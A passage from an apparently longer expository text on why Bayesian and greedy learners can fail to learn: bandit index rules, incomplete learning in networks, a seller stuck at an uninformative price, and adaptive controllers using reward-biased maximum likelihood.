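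The optimal rule is to take the option with the highest index in every period. For one proof, *Algorithms and Uncertainty*, a set of lecture notes from 2018–19, defines the index as an option's *fair charge*, the fee per trial at which a learner free to stop at any time would just break even. Suppose the learner pays an option's fair charge each time they try it, and the fee is lowered to match whenever bad results push the fair charge below it. No strategy can then make an expected profit, so any strategy's expected discounted reward is at most its expected discounted fees.

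The index rule reaches this limit because it breaks even and pays the highest fees first. It breaks even because it never leaves an option whose index is still above the fee. Since the fee for each option can only go down, no other order gives a larger discounted total.

The argument requires the options to be independent, so that an option's sequence of fees depends only on its own results. *The Gittins index is optimal for dynamic allocation with conditionally independent filtrations* (Wang, 2023) relaxes this to a form of conditional independence. The theorem also requires geometric discounting over an infinite future. According to *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (Jacko, 2019), the index rule is only an approximation for a trial with a fixed number of patients.

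### Why patience does not remove the failure

In the example, A's index is always 0.5, because the learner has nothing to find out about A. The optimal learner takes B until B's index falls below 0.5, then takes A forever. Berry and Fristedt (1979), in *Bernoulli One-Armed Bandits*, prove that for a wide range of ways to discount the future, once it is optimal to take the known option, it remains optimal.

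A simple bound shows that the switch must sometimes come too early. After $n$ failures and no successes, B's expected utility is $1/(n+2)$, so one more trial costs $\frac12-\frac{1}{n+2}$ compared with taking A. The benefit can be no greater than if that trial revealed B's rate exactly. Under the learner's posterior, knowing the rate would be worth $2^{-(n+2)}/(n+2)$ in each later period, and the discounted number of later periods is $\delta/(1-\delta)$. The cost exceeds the largest possible benefit as soon as

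$$n\,2^{\,n+1}>\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}.$$

| Discount factor | Failures in a row at the start after which the learner has dropped B | Chance of such a run if B's rate is 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2 | 9% |
| 0.99 | 4 | 0.8% |
| 0.999 | 7 | 0.02% |

The last column is a lower limit on the chance that the learner gives up B, because other unlucky sequences can have the same effect. The chance falls quickly as the learner becomes more patient, but for any discount factor below 1, some finite run of failures is enough to make the learner give up B.

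In *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, Rothschild (1974) considered a shop that can charge one of two prices and does not know how likely a customer is to buy at either. He showed that even if the shop experiments optimally, it has a positive probability of settling on the less profitable price. Two shops with identical customers can therefore end up charging different prices permanently.

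In *Incomplete Learning from Endogenous Data in Dynamic Allocation*, Brezzi and Lai (2000) extended the result to general reward distributions and any finite number of independent options. With positive probability, the optimal learner takes the best option only finitely often. This is *incomplete learning*, in which the learner's beliefs settle without identifying the true model. If the learner took two options infinitely often, it would learn both their rates, the learning components would vanish and the indices would approach the true rates. Unless these were equal, the worse option's index would eventually stay below the other's, and the learner would stop taking it. So the learner settles on a single option, which can be the wrong one after unlucky early results.

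These theorems show that the probability of failure is positive, but not how large it is. That probability becomes small as the discount factor approaches one. Fudenberg, Romanyuk and Strack (2017) note in *Active learning with a misspecified prior* that, in the standard models of experimentation, a correctly specified learner that is patient enough will, with high probability, learn enough to take the best action.

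Jacko's survey describes a 1981 result by Frank Kelly for two options of unknown quality. Under a technical condition on the priors, the index rule becomes *least failures first* as the discount factor approaches one. The learner chooses the option that has failed less often, and breaks ties in favour of the one with more successes.

A learner who follows this rule never stops trying either option, and so learns both rates but keeps using the worse option. If the true rates are 0.5 and 0.7, keeping the failures equal means 3 trials of the worse option for every 5 of the better one. The learner then succeeds in 62.5% of periods, compared with 70% from always taking the better option. In Kelly's account, by contrast, a learner with a discount factor just below 1 starts with least failures first, gradually moves away from it, and finally settles on one option.

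Between these extremes, a learner can keep trying both options but take the apparently worse one less and less often, as Thompson sampling does. When the number of trials is known and finite, the optimal design loses little compared with knowing the better option from the start. Jacko calculates that with uniform priors on two treatments and 3,000 patients, it gives about 5 fewer successes on average. Three designs that follow the treatment with the better record were among the worst in all four of his test cases, one of which had true success rates of 0.5 and 0.7. They stuck to one treatment too readily, and quite often it was the worse one.

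### Options that teach about each other

So far, taking A could not change the learner's beliefs about B. But often one unknown quantity affects several options, so a learner can find out about an option it has stopped taking from the results of those it still takes.

In the extreme case, the success rates of the two options add up to 1. A failure with one option is then the same evidence as a success with the other, so both options are equally informative. The learner therefore has no reason to give up utility for information. Jacko's survey credits Bradt and colleagues with proving in 1956 that the myopic rule is optimal in this case under any prior.

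Mersereau, Rusmevichientong and Tsitsiklis (2009), in *A Structured Multiarmed Bandit Problem and the Greedy Policy*, study any number of options whose rewards all depend on one unknown number $Z$. The expected reward of option $i$ is $\eta_i+u_iZ$, where the learner knows $\eta_i$ and $u_i$. If no $u_i$ is zero, subtracting $\eta_i$ from a reward and dividing by $u_i$ gives a noisy reading of $Z$, and the average of these readings converges to $Z$ under every rule for choosing. The myopic and optimal learners both settle on the best option with probability one.

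Adding a single option with $u_i=0$ removes the guarantee, because choosing it gives no information about $Z$. Mersereau and colleagues call this a retirement option and show that both learners may then choose it forever even though another option is better. Option A in the example is a retirement option.

Slivkins and colleagues also state the previous section's decoy condition for greedy learning in terms of the options themselves. An inferior option is *self-identifiable* if every model in the class that gives the option its true expected reward also ranks some other option above it. A problem is self-identifiable if all its inferior options are. This is the same as having no decoy, so it is the exact condition for greedy choice to succeed in a finite class.

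For example, if the rates of A and B are known to add up to 1.2, a learner that stays with A long enough to find that A's rate is 0.5 can infer that B's is 0.7. No model that fits the data on A can then rank A first. If the total is unknown, a rate of 0.5 for A is consistent with B being worse, so the problem is not self-identifiable.

A shared structure is not always enough, though. Consider a grower who decides each season whether to irrigate and whether to add lime. Each measure raises the expected yield by its effect if she uses it and lowers it by the same amount if she doesn't. The true effects are 0.6 for irrigation and 0.2 for lime, so doing both gives 0.8. If she irrigates without lime, she gets 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. But she would expect the same yield if the effects were 0.2 for irrigation and −0.2 for lime, in which case she would be right to leave out the lime. She can therefore go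 on believing in these false effects forever, even though she knows exactly how the two effects combine. Slivkins and colleagues find decoys like this false pair for almost every problem in this linear family, and also where the learner knows only that similar options have similar rewards.

Variation in the options' features can remove the decoys. In many applications, each option has measured features that change from period to period, and the reward depends on them through one set of weights shared by all options. If each option's features vary in enough directions, independently of the other options' features, any fixed rule for choosing will eventually reveal all the weights, and the greedy learner succeeds. Decoys can return if the features vary too little.

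When greedy choice succeeds, it is mostly because of the problem's structure, and many other rules would succeed too. Slivkins and colleagues consider every rule that meets one modest requirement, which is never to take an option once the data have established, with high confidence, its exact expected reward and that another option is better. In a self-identifiable problem, a limited number of trials establishes both for any inferior option, because the possible rewards in a finite class are a minimum distance apart. Every rule that meets the requirement therefore has a shortfall that grows more slowly than time, though the shortfall can still be large in practice if that minimum distance is small.

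They also cite negative results for myopic Bayesian learners. These results assume a strong form of full support, in which the prior density is above some positive constant for every possible list of expected rewards, which ensures that the prior includes the decoys.

### Communities of learners

A sequence of people can fail in the same way as one learner. On a review site, each customer sees what earlier customers chose and how it turned out, then picks what looks best for a single purchase. As Slivkins and colleagues observe, the customers together act as a greedy learner. If they all start with the uniform prior of the example, there is a 43% chance that they will stop choosing B, after which no customer has an incentive to try it again.

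Learners who act at the same time face a further trade-off. Suppose the example has ten myopic learners, each making one trial per period. If they work in isolation, each has a 43% chance of dropping B, but all ten drop it only about once in 4,800 cases. If they pool their results after every period, they all hold the same belief and make the same choice. The chance that they drop B is then about 6%, and most of that risk comes from the first ten trials. Pooling makes each learner much less likely to drop B, but far more likely that all of them do, leaving nobody to produce evidence about it.

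In 1998 the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal analysed networks of such learners in *Learning from Neighbours*. Each learner is myopic and sees its neighbours' actions and outcomes as well as its own. It updates on the outcomes by Bayes' rule but does not use a neighbour's choices to infer what that neighbour may have seen elsewhere. A connected network can fail to find the better option, but its members all do equally well in the long run, because anyone whose neighbour kept doing better would learn of it and switch.

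Bala and Goyal describe a society in which everyone watches the same small group, which they call a royal family. If that group gets bad results from the better action, everyone can turn away from it, however large the society is. Society does learn if it has enough members whose neighbourhoods do not overlap, because some of them will almost certainly get good early results from the better action, keep taking it, and eventually persuade the rest.

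The philosopher Kevin Zollman applied this model to science in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007). His simulated scientists choose between an established treatment and a new one, test only the treatment they currently think better, and share results with their neighbours. He compared communities in which everyone sees every result with sparser ones, such as a ring in which each scientist sees the results of two others. The sparser communities were slower to agree but more often agreed on the better treatment. In a fully connected community, one misleading set of results reaches everyone at once and can end all testing of the better treatment, whereas in a ring some scientists keep testing that treatment long enough to correct the mistake.

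Zollman's main historical example in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010) is research into the cause of stomach ulcers. A large study in 1954 found no bacteria in stomach biopsies, and most researchers gave up the bacterial hypothesis until Robin Warren and Barry Marshall revived it in the 1980s. In Zollman's simulations, stubborn starting beliefs can protect a community in the same way as sparse communication. But when a community has both, its scientists may disagree for so long that they never settle on the better treatment.

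In 2017, Sarah Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor challenged the robustness of these findings in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* They varied the parameters and found that sparse networks have a real advantage only when the problem is hard, meaning that the treatments are nearly equal, each scientist collects little data, and the community is small. Otherwise, both kinds of network almost always succeed, and the fully connected one is faster.

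The worked example behaves in the same way. If each of the ten learners made ten trials per period instead of one, with B's rate at 0.7, the chance that their first pooled results would favour A would be below one in ten thousand. If B's rate were 0.501 and each learner made a thousand trials, a setting close to Zollman's, the ten thousand pooled trials would contain 5,010 successes on average, only 10 more than half. The standard deviation would be 50, so there would be a 42% chance that the whole community would drop B after one period. For a community that can run larger experiments, collecting more data before anyone gives up an option is a safer remedy than restricting communication.

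## A seller who does not know the demand curve

The learner in the previous section missed out on the better option because it stopped choosing it. A seller who can charge any price may fail to learn even though he keeps selling, one of his models is true, and nearly every price he charges gives him some evidence. This is because the evidence from each customer can shrink so fast that he never finds out which model is true.

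Suppose customers arrive one at a time, and each either buys one unit at the posted price or leaves. The seller has no costs and can charge any price $p$ up to 2. He knows that the probability of a sale is either $1-0.5p$ (the steep curve) or $0.625-0.2p$ (the flat curve).

| Price | Chance of a sale, steep curve | Chance of a sale, flat curve | Expected revenue, steep curve | Expected revenue, flat curve |
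|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.500 | 0.425 | 0.500 | 0.425 |
| 1.25 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.469 | 0.469 |
| 1.5625 | 0.219 | 0.313 | 0.342 | 0.488 |

The best price is 1 under the steep curve and 1.5625 under the flat one. The curves cross at 1.25, so a sale at that price is equally likely under both, which makes the price uninformative.

### A belief that never moves

Let $\mu$ be the probability that the seller gives to the steep curve. His expected revenue at price $p$ is $p\,[(0.625+0.375\mu)-(0.2+0.3\mu)\,p]$, and a myopic seller maximizes it by charging

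$$p(\mu)=\frac{0.625+0.375\mu}{0.4+0.6\mu}.$$

With $\mu=1/3$ this price is $0.75/0.6 = 1.25$. Whatever the customer does, the seller's belief stays at 1/3, so he charges 1.25 again and earns 0.469 per customer forever. He loses about 6% of the best possible revenue if the steep curve is true (0.500 per customer) and about 4% if the flat curve is true (0.488).

His forecasts for the price he charges are perfect, as the general guarantee requires, but he again underestimates what the alternatives would yield. He expects 0.450 from a price of 1, which would yield 0.500 under the steep curve, and 0.440 from a price of 1.5625, which would yield 0.488 under the flat one.

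In *Some People Never Learn, Rationally*, Loertscher and McLennan (2020) call a belief *critical* if a learner who holds it chooses an uninformative action. A seller is unlikely to start with a belief of exactly 1/3, so a critical belief matters mainly if beliefs can approach it from other starting points.

### Why beliefs drift towards it

Suppose the seller initially assigns probability 1/2 to the steep curve. He charges 1.16, where the chance of a sale is 0.420 under the steep curve and 0.393 under the flat one. A sale raises his belief to 0.516 and a refusal lowers it to 0.489. As his belief approaches 1/3, his price approaches 1.25 and he learns less from each customer.

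Let $x$ be the distance between his belief and 1/3. When $x$ is small, his price differs from 1.25 by about $0.625x$, and the two chances of a sale differ by 0.3 times that, or $0.1875x$. Bayes' rule moves a belief by $\mu(1-\mu)$ times this difference, divided by the probability of what happened. Since $\mu(1-\mu)$ is about 2/9, a sale moves his belief away from 1/3 by

$$\frac{2}{9}\cdot\frac{0.1875x}{0.375}=\frac{x}{9},$$

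and a refusal moves it towards 1/3 by

$$\frac{2}{9}\cdot\frac{0.1875x}{0.625}=\frac{x}{15}.$$

A sale therefore multiplies the distance by 10/9 and a refusal multiplies it by 14/15. Both steps shrink in proportion to the distance.

The average change in the distance is zero, because $0.375\times\frac19$ equals $0.625\times\frac1{15}$. But the factors multiply, and a run of factors that average 1 tends to shrink a number: a rise of 10% followed by a fall of 10% leaves 99%. The logarithm of the distance turns the product into a sum, and its expected change per customer is

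$$0.375\log\frac{10}{9}+0.625\log\frac{14}{15}\approx-0.0036.$$

This holds whichever curve is true, because near 1.25 both give almost the same chance of a sale. By the law of large numbers, a belief that stays near 1/3 typically halves its distance from 1/3 about every 190 customers. Loertscher and McLennan compare the process to a ratchet, because a move towards the critical belief makes the following steps smaller and is therefore harder to undo.

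### How often the seller gets stuck

Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (*Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*, 2010) prove that a myopic seller's belief can never jump over the critical value when both demand curves are straight lines. In the example, each refusal moves the belief at most 7% of the way to 1/3. A belief that starts at 1/2 therefore stays above 1/3, and in the long run it can only go to 1/3 or to 1.

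If the flat curve is true, the belief cannot go to 1, because evidence does not drive the probability of the true model to zero. The seller is then certain to end at 1/3. For the steep curve, Harrison and colleagues use the fact that the average final belief, taken over the prior, must equal the starting belief. If $s$ is the overall probability of ending at 1/3, then

$$\frac13\,s+1\cdot(1-s)=\frac12,$$

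so $s=3/4$. The flat curve accounts for 1/2 of this, which leaves 1/4 for the steep curve. So even if the steep curve is true, the seller has a 50% chance of getting stuck.

Averaged over the two curves, the seller loses about 3.6% of the revenue he would earn if he knew the curve. When he gets stuck, his odds move from even to 2 to 1 in favour of the flat curve and stay there, however many sales and refusals he observes. Those odds are calibrated, because one in three sellers who get stuck faces the steep curve.

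In 1984, the economist Andrew McLennan analysed a seller who does not know which of two linear demand curves is the true one. Rothschild's shop could charge only two prices, but McLennan showed that learning can also fail when the seller can choose from a continuum of prices, even for some sellers who care about the future. His argument relied on the barrier at the critical belief. Loertscher and McLennan's later argument relies on the drift towards that belief, so it also covers cases where beliefs can cross it.

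### The slope of the pricing rule

Loertscher and McLennan's condition depends on how strongly the action responds to the belief near the critical point. Suppose the seller still charges 1.25 at belief 1/3, but that near this point his price moves by $s$ for each unit of belief. The myopic rule has $s=0.625$. The calculation above then gives a factor of $1+0.178s$ after a sale and $1-0.107s$ after a refusal, and the expected change in the logarithm of the distance is

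$$0.375\log|1+0.178s|+0.625\log|1-0.107s|.$$

If this is negative, a seller whose belief starts close enough to 1/3 has a positive probability of converging to 1/3. If this is positive and his belief does not start at exactly 1/3, the probability of converging to 1/3 is zero.

The expression is negative whenever both factors are positive, because the factors average 1 and the logarithm is concave. The seller escapes only if his price reacts so strongly that a refusal moves his belief past 1/3 and far to the other side. In the example, this requires a slope of about 13.8, 22 times the myopic slope.

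A more cautious seller, with a smaller slope, is not much more likely to get stuck. In an earlier draft of the same paper, Loertscher and McLennan (2012) find that when the seller already experiments little near the critical belief, experimenting even less mainly slows the process down, because the drift and the random movement shrink in the same proportion.

With more than two models, beliefs can also move at right angles to the line joining the current belief to the critical one, which always increases the distance between the two. The drift is therefore downwards only if the evidence moves beliefs mostly along that line. Loertscher and McLennan construct examples in which this happens for any finite number of models.

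But such traps require a coincidence. Three straight demand curves do not generally cross at one point. If each customer could buy none, one or two units, a price would be uninformative only if the models agreed on two probabilities at once, which they usually would not. Loertscher and McLennan expect these traps to arise naturally only when there are two possible outcomes, such as a sale and a refusal.

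One exception could matter in practice. Suppose the law has fixed a price for many years and then lets sellers choose. A seller with a long sales record at the old price can rule out every demand curve that doesn't fit it. The remaining curves all predict nearly the same demand at that price, so the seller would learn almost nothing by continuing to charge it.

### What patience changes

Loertscher and McLennan extend the result to slightly patient sellers. If each belief has a single best myopic price, and revenue falls strictly as the price moves away from it, then the optimal price and its slope change continuously as the discount factor rises from zero. A slightly patient seller therefore still charges 1.25 at some belief near 1/3.

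That belief can only be 1/3. At any other belief, some other price earns more today, and the information it brings cannot reduce later earnings. Since the slope has changed only a little, the logarithm of the distance still drifts downwards, and the seller can still get stuck. The theorem gives no threshold for how small the discount factor must be.

A sufficiently patient seller does not keep charging 1.25. Suppose he believes the curve is steep with probability 1/3 and charges 2 once. The steep curve allows no sale at that price, so a sale would prove the curve is flat. He expects 0.300 from this customer instead of 0.469, a loss of 0.169. With probability 0.15 he makes the sale and earns 0.0195 more from every later customer. After a refusal, his belief in the steep curve rises to 0.39, and adjusting his price to it gains him slightly more. On average he gains 0.0033 per later customer,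 which repays the loss if his discount factor is above about 0.98. Because he can repeat the experiment, departing from 1.25 is also worthwhile at somewhat lower discount factors.

The two-option learner of the previous section could fail at any discount factor below 1 because the uninformative option was the best choice if the other option was bad. The price 1.25 is best under neither curve, so staying there costs the seller money whichever curve is true. A patient enough seller will therefore give up some immediate earnings to find out which one it is.

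His pricing rule must then have a jump. Any continuous rule that charges about 1 when he is nearly sure of the steep curve, and about 1.56 when he is nearly sure of the flat one, charges the uninformative price, 1.25, at some belief in between. Loertscher and McLennan note that the optimal rule for a discount factor near 1 skips this price. They suspect that for every discount factor below 1 there are other problems, with slower learning, in which even the optimal seller can get stuck, but have not proved it.

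### Where beliefs can come to rest

As in this example, a learner's beliefs must converge if one of its models is true, because those beliefs are probabilities between 0 and 1 that form a martingale under the prior. This argument explains the convergence that Easley and Kiefer established, and it applies to both myopic and patient learners.

The limit must be a belief that the learner's own action leaves unchanged. If the action were informative, some outcome would move the belief by at least a fixed amount, with a probability that did not shrink to zero, so the belief could not settle. Loertscher and McLennan prove that with finitely many models and an action that varies continuously with the belief, beliefs converge either to certainty of one model or to a critical belief, at which the chosen action is uninformative. Under correct specification, the learner can become certain only of the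 true model.

At a limit belief, an optimal learner's action must also maximize expected utility in the current period, however patient the learner is. The learner is no longer gaining information, so it has no reason to accept less utility today than it could get. Learning can therefore be incomplete only at uncertain beliefs where the myopically best action is uninformative about the models the learner still considers possible. For each such belief, one then checks whether a learner with the given discount factor would rather experiment. If there are no such beliefs, or the learner would rather experiment at all of them, learning is complete.

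With two demand curves there is only one candidate to check, but many real sellers would consider a continuum of lines. Kiefer and Nyarko (1989), in *Optimal Control of an Unknown Linear Process with Learning*, study a learner whose outcome is a linear function of its action, with unknown parameters. They prove that beliefs and actions converge when the learner discounts the future and accounts for the value of information. Their proof does not require a conjugate prior, a type statisticians often choose because it keeps the updating simple.

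If such a learner's action settles at some value, the data reveal the line's height there but may not reveal its slope. A seller can know exactly how many customers buy at his price and still not know whether to raise it. This does not require a coincidence, because wherever he settles, his own data rule out all lines except those that cross at his price.

### When small experiments are enough

Learning is *adequate* if the learner eventually gets the highest payoff it could get if it knew the true model, even if it never identifies that model. The seller who gets stuck at 1.25 has not learned adequately. Aghion and colleagues first study when learning is adequate for payoffs without noise, then add noise. Without noise, one observation of an action reveals its exact payoff, and three properties of the payoff function can let the learner learn adequately from experiments that sacrifice little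 payoff.

The first is continuity, which ensures that a small enough change in action barely lowers the payoff. If the payoff can drop suddenly, even the smallest change may lower it by a fixed amount, and an impatient learner may refuse to take that risk.

The learner must also be able to tell from nearby payoffs where the best action lies, so continuity alone is not enough. This is possible if the payoff rises steadily to a single peak and then falls. A small step to each side then shows whether the learner is at the peak and, if not, which way to go. With two peaks, a learner at the lower one sees the payoff fall on both sides. It would have to move through lower payoffs to find the higher peak, and it won't do this if it cares little about the future.

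A very strong kind of smoothness can replace the assumption of a single peak. An *analytic* function equals a power series near every point, and its values on any short interval determine it everywhere. A learner who knows that its payoff function is analytic could in principle find a distant peak by experimenting only very close to its current choice. Derivatives of every order are not enough for this, because two functions that have them can agree near the current choice and differ far away.

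Patience helps where these properties fail. Loertscher and McLennan cite a theorem by Aghion and colleagues showing that, as the discount factor approaches 1, the learner's discounted payoff per period approaches that of someone who knows the truth.

The seller's revenue has all three properties under both curves. If he could observe the probability of a sale directly, he could charge 1.26 and learn at once which curve was true, at a cost of 0.00003. He gets stuck because he sees only individual sales and refusals, and this noise removes the advantage of small experiments.

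At belief 1/3, moving the price by $\varepsilon$ away from 1.25 costs $0.3\varepsilon^2$ per customer in expected revenue and yields about $0.19\varepsilon^2$ nats of evidence, so the cost per nat does not depend on the size of the price change. Starting from even odds, it takes about 400 customers at a price of 1 to reach odds of a hundred to one, and about 240,000 customers at 1.26. The total cost is between 7 and 8 units of revenue in both cases, but the smaller price change delays the benefit of learning.

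### Keeping the price away from the crossing

Harrison and colleagues had in mind lenders who quote a rate to each loan applicant. They note that companies commonly estimate demand by Bayesian methods and then charge the price that looks best. A seller's shortfall in expected revenue compared with someone who knows the true demand curve is often called *regret*. Harrison and colleagues express it as a number of customers by dividing the shortfall by the best possible expected revenue per customer.

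In Harrison and colleagues' main example, the demand curves $1.4-0.9p$ and $0.8-0.3p$ cross at a price of 1, so sales at that price are uninformative about which curve is correct. A myopic seller who starts with even odds has a regret of about 27 customers after the first 500, and the regret keeps growing in proportion to the number of customers. Harrison and colleagues prove that regret grows at least this fast under any pricing rule that leaves the seller uncertain in the limit, unless the uninformative price is the best one.

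Myopic pricing does not always fail. In another example, with S-shaped (logit) demand curves, expected revenue has two peaks when the seller is unsure which curve is correct. As his belief in the curve with the higher best price passes 0.54, the myopic price jumps from 0.87 to 3.12. The uninformative price, 0.95, falls in this gap, so he never charges it or anything very close to it. His regret stays below 4 customers. But in the other families of demand curves that Harrison and colleagues tried, getting stuck was the norm.

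Their simplest repair forbids prices within a fixed distance of the crossing and otherwise leaves the seller myopic. The two chances of a sale then always differ by at least some minimum amount, so the probability he gives to the false curve falls exponentially on average. His total regret stays below a constant, however many customers arrive. In simulations of the example with straight lines, the width of the forbidden band made a large difference:

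| Minimum distance from the crossing price | Regret after 100 customers | After 1,000 | After 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6.0 | 32.3 | 39.6 |
| 0.10 | 5.7 | 17.3 | 18.3 |
| 0.20 | 4.6 | 7.2 | 6.9 |

A narrow band costs the seller little per customer, but he stays uncertain for longer and charges a poor price in the meantime. Once he is nearly sure of the curve, a band this narrow costs nothing, because the best price under each curve lies outside it.

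Under the other repair, the seller charges the myopic price unless his belief is close to the critical one, in which case he charges a fixed experimental price. This also keeps total regret below a constant. With the best settings that Harrison and colleagues tried, regret after 2,000 customers was only 4.1. But the experimental price must be informative. When they set it to the crossing price, regret rose to as much as 144.

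A seller who considers many demand curves has no obvious band of prices to forbid, because almost any price may be a point where some of the curves cross. He can instead keep varying his price slightly. Huh, Kim and Lin (2019), in *Bayesian Dithering for Learning*, propose this for a seller with several products, who sets prices randomly around the myopic ones so that he keeps learning.

With a continuum of possible demand lines, the seller can no longer keep his total regret below a constant. Suppose he serves $T$ customers and the squares of his deliberate price changes add up to $J$. Leaving constants aside, the changes cost him about $J$ in revenue. His estimate of the best price then has a squared error of about $1/J$, which costs him about $T/J$ over all the customers. The sum $J+T/J$ is smallest when $J=\sqrt T$, so regret grows like the square root of the number of customers.

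He can achieve this rate with price changes that shrink in proportion to $t^{-1/4}$, where $t$ is the number of customers so far. By the ten-thousandth customer, the changes are a tenth of their original size. They shrink slowly enough that the total evidence from them grows without limit. Under the myopic rule with two curves, the price approaches the crossing exponentially fast, so the total evidence stays finite.

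## A controller that estimates a system while steering it

The seller had to weigh today's revenue against information about demand. Control engineers face the same conflict when they build a regulator for a machine whose behaviour they know only roughly. *Reward-Biased Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Linear Stochastic Bandits* (Hung, Hsieh and colleagues, 2020) recounts that Feldbaum recognised this in 1960. He used the term dual control for the need to keep a system on course while disturbing it enough to reveal how it works.

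The engineers' problem also has a *state*, such as the temperature of a furnace, which each action changes and carries over to the next period. In a *controlled Markov chain*, the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and the action. A *policy* gives an action for each state, and the goal is to find the policy with the highest long-run average reward or, equivalently, the lowest average cost.

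The standard method, *certainty equivalence*, extends the greedy learner's rule from single actions to policies. In each period, the controller finds the model that best fits its data so far (the maximum likelihood estimate) and applies the policy that would be optimal if that model were true.

### What the data reveal under feedback

Mandl analysed a controller of this kind in *Estimation and control in Markov chains* (1974). *Reward Biased Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Reinforcement Learning* (Mete, Singh and colleagues, 2020) states his identifiability condition, which requires any two different models to give different probabilities for the next state, whatever the present state and action. Every action then helps distinguish between any two models, so the estimate converges to the truth and the controller earns the highest possible average reward. The condition is very strict. The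 diner's problem violates it because two models that differ only about the Bell give the same probabilities for the Anchor.

Borkar and Varaiya (1979), in *Adaptive control of Markov chains. I. Finite parameter set*, showed that without the condition, the estimate converges to a model that gives the true probabilities of the next state under the policy the controller is using. Engineers call this *closed-loop identification*. Like the general guarantee for played actions, this result does not cover other policies.

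A system with a single number $x$ as its state shows why:

$$x_{t+1}=a\,x_t+b\,u_t+w_{t+1}.$$

Here $u_t$ is the control and $w_{t+1}$ is a random shock. If the controller always sets $u_t=-k\,x_t$, the equation becomes

$$x_{t+1}=(a-bk)\,x_t+w_{t+1}.$$

The data now determine $a-bk$ but not $a$ and $b$ separately. With $k=0.5$, for example, the $(a, b)$ pairs (1, 1) and (0.8, 0.6) both give 0.5, so no amount of data can distinguish them.

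*Achieving Optimality in Adaptive Control* (Campi, 1997) uses this system to show how a controller gets stuck. The shocks are normal with variance 1, and the cost per period is $\frac{25}{24}x^2+u^2$. The controller knows that $a$ is between 0 and 1 and that $b=(8a-3)/5$. The true values are $a=0$ and $b=-0.6$, so the best policy is to always set $u=0$, which has an average cost of 25/24, or about 1.04.

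The system starts at $x=1$ with no control, so the next state is simply the first shock. If this shock is above 1, which happens with probability 16%, the best-fitting model is $a=1$, $b=1$, for which the optimal $k$ is 5/8. With this $k$, every model the controller considers gives $a-bk=3/8$. The models therefore all make the same predictions from then on, and the estimate never changes. The controller's loss is 5/3 per period, 60% more than necessary.

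### Why the estimate errs towards pessimism

Kumar and Becker (1982), in *A new family of optimal adaptive controllers for Markov chains*, found a way out, which starts from the observation that such errors all go in one direction. Let $J(\pi,\theta)$ be the long-run average reward of policy $\pi$ under model $\theta$, and $J^*(\theta)$ the highest reward that any policy can earn under $\theta$. Write $\theta_0$ for the true model, $\hat\theta$ for the limiting estimate and $\hat\pi$ for the policy that is optimal under it. Then

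$$J^*(\hat\theta)=J(\hat\pi,\hat\theta)=J(\hat\pi,\theta_0)\le J^*(\theta_0).$$

The first equality holds because $\hat\pi$ is optimal for $\hat\theta$. The second holds because, by closed-loop identification, the estimated and true models give the same probabilities while the controller uses $\hat\pi$. The inequality holds because $\hat\pi$ may not be the best policy for the true system. The best performance achievable under the limiting estimate is therefore never higher than under the true system, though it may be lower. The asymmetry between overrated and underrated actions thus also applies to whole policies.

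Campi's example is an extreme case. With $k=5/8$, the cost is exactly 5/3 per period under every model in the family, so the lowest cost achievable under each model is at most 5/3. Under the model on which the controller gets stuck, the lowest achievable cost is exactly 5/3, which makes that model the most pessimistic in the family.

For some goals this pessimism cannot arise. If the cost function includes only $x^2$ and no penalty on control, the best $k$ under any model makes $a-bk$ zero. When the estimate matches the true system under that $k$, the true $a-bk$ is also zero, so the controller is optimal even if its estimates of $a$ and $b$ are both wrong. *Self tuning regulators* (1975) reports that a regulator with this goal can converge to the right control even when its model leaves out part of the system. Campi attributes such successes to special properties of this cost function.

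### The fading bonus

Since the error always goes one way, Kumar and Becker proposed pushing the estimate the other way. Their controller chooses the model that maximizes

$$\alpha(t)\,J^*(\theta)+\sum_{s<t}\log p_\theta(x_{s+1}\mid x_s,u_s),$$

where $p_\theta$ is the probability of the next state under $\theta$. The first term is a *fading bonus* for models that promise high reward. Its weight $\alpha(t)$ goes to infinity, but $\alpha(t)/t$ goes to zero. The method's usual name is *reward-biased maximum likelihood*.

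The growing weight rules out pessimistic estimates. In a finite class, a false model's log-likelihood can exceed the true model's by only a limited amount. If the false model's optimal performance is worse than the true model's, the true model's larger bonus eventually outweighs that difference, so in the limit $J^*(\hat\theta)\ge J^*(\theta_0)$.

Closed-loop identification still holds because the bonus grows slowly. If a model mispredicts what the controller observes, evidence against it builds up in proportion to the number of periods in which the controller acts on it. The bonus grows more slowly than $t$, so the share of periods spent on such models goes to zero. The chain above therefore still holds for the models that the controller uses in a lasting share of periods. Together, the two inequalities give $J^*(\hat\theta) = J^*(\theta_0)$, so $\hat\pi$ is optimal for the true system.

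The diner example shows what goes wrong with other weights. For simplicity, suppose she knows that the Anchor's figure is 0.6, so only two models remain. The highest expected utility is 0.9 if the Bell is good and 0.6 if it is poor, a difference of 0.3. A bad first meal at the Bell gives the poor model a lead of $\log 7$, or 1.95 nats. She goes back on the first evening $t$ on which $0.3\,\alpha(t)$ exceeds 1.95.

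| Weight | Return to a good Bell after a bad first meal | Average visits to a poor Bell in 10,000 evenings |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 5 | Never | 2 |
| $\log t$ | Evening 657 | 3 |
| $\sqrt t$ | Evening 43 | 30 |
| $t$ | Evening 7 | 2,900 |

With a bounded weight she may never go back, just as with no bonus. With a weight that grows as fast as $t$, she soon returns if the Bell is good, but if it is poor she still spends 29% of her evenings there forever. With either of the two weights in between, she avoids both failures in the long run, although with $\log t$ she may stay away from a good Bell for almost two years.

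### Why a better prior is not enough

A Bayesian's log-posterior is the log-likelihood plus the log-prior, apart from a constant that is the same for every model. So if a learner acts on its most probable model, a prior that favours optimistic models is a bonus with a fixed weight. If the diner's weight were fixed at 10, the bonus would be 3 nats, the same as prior odds of 20 to 1 that the Bell is good. She would go back after one bad meal but not after two, because two bad meals favour the poor model by 3.9 nats, which is more than the bonus.

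A stronger prior makes the failure rarer but does not rule it out. A diner who began 99% sure that the Bell was good would still never return after three bad meals in a row, which have a probability of one in a thousand. The fading bonus works because its weight keeps growing after new evidence stops arriving. This amounts to repeatedly changing the prior to favour optimistic models, which Bayes' rule does not allow.

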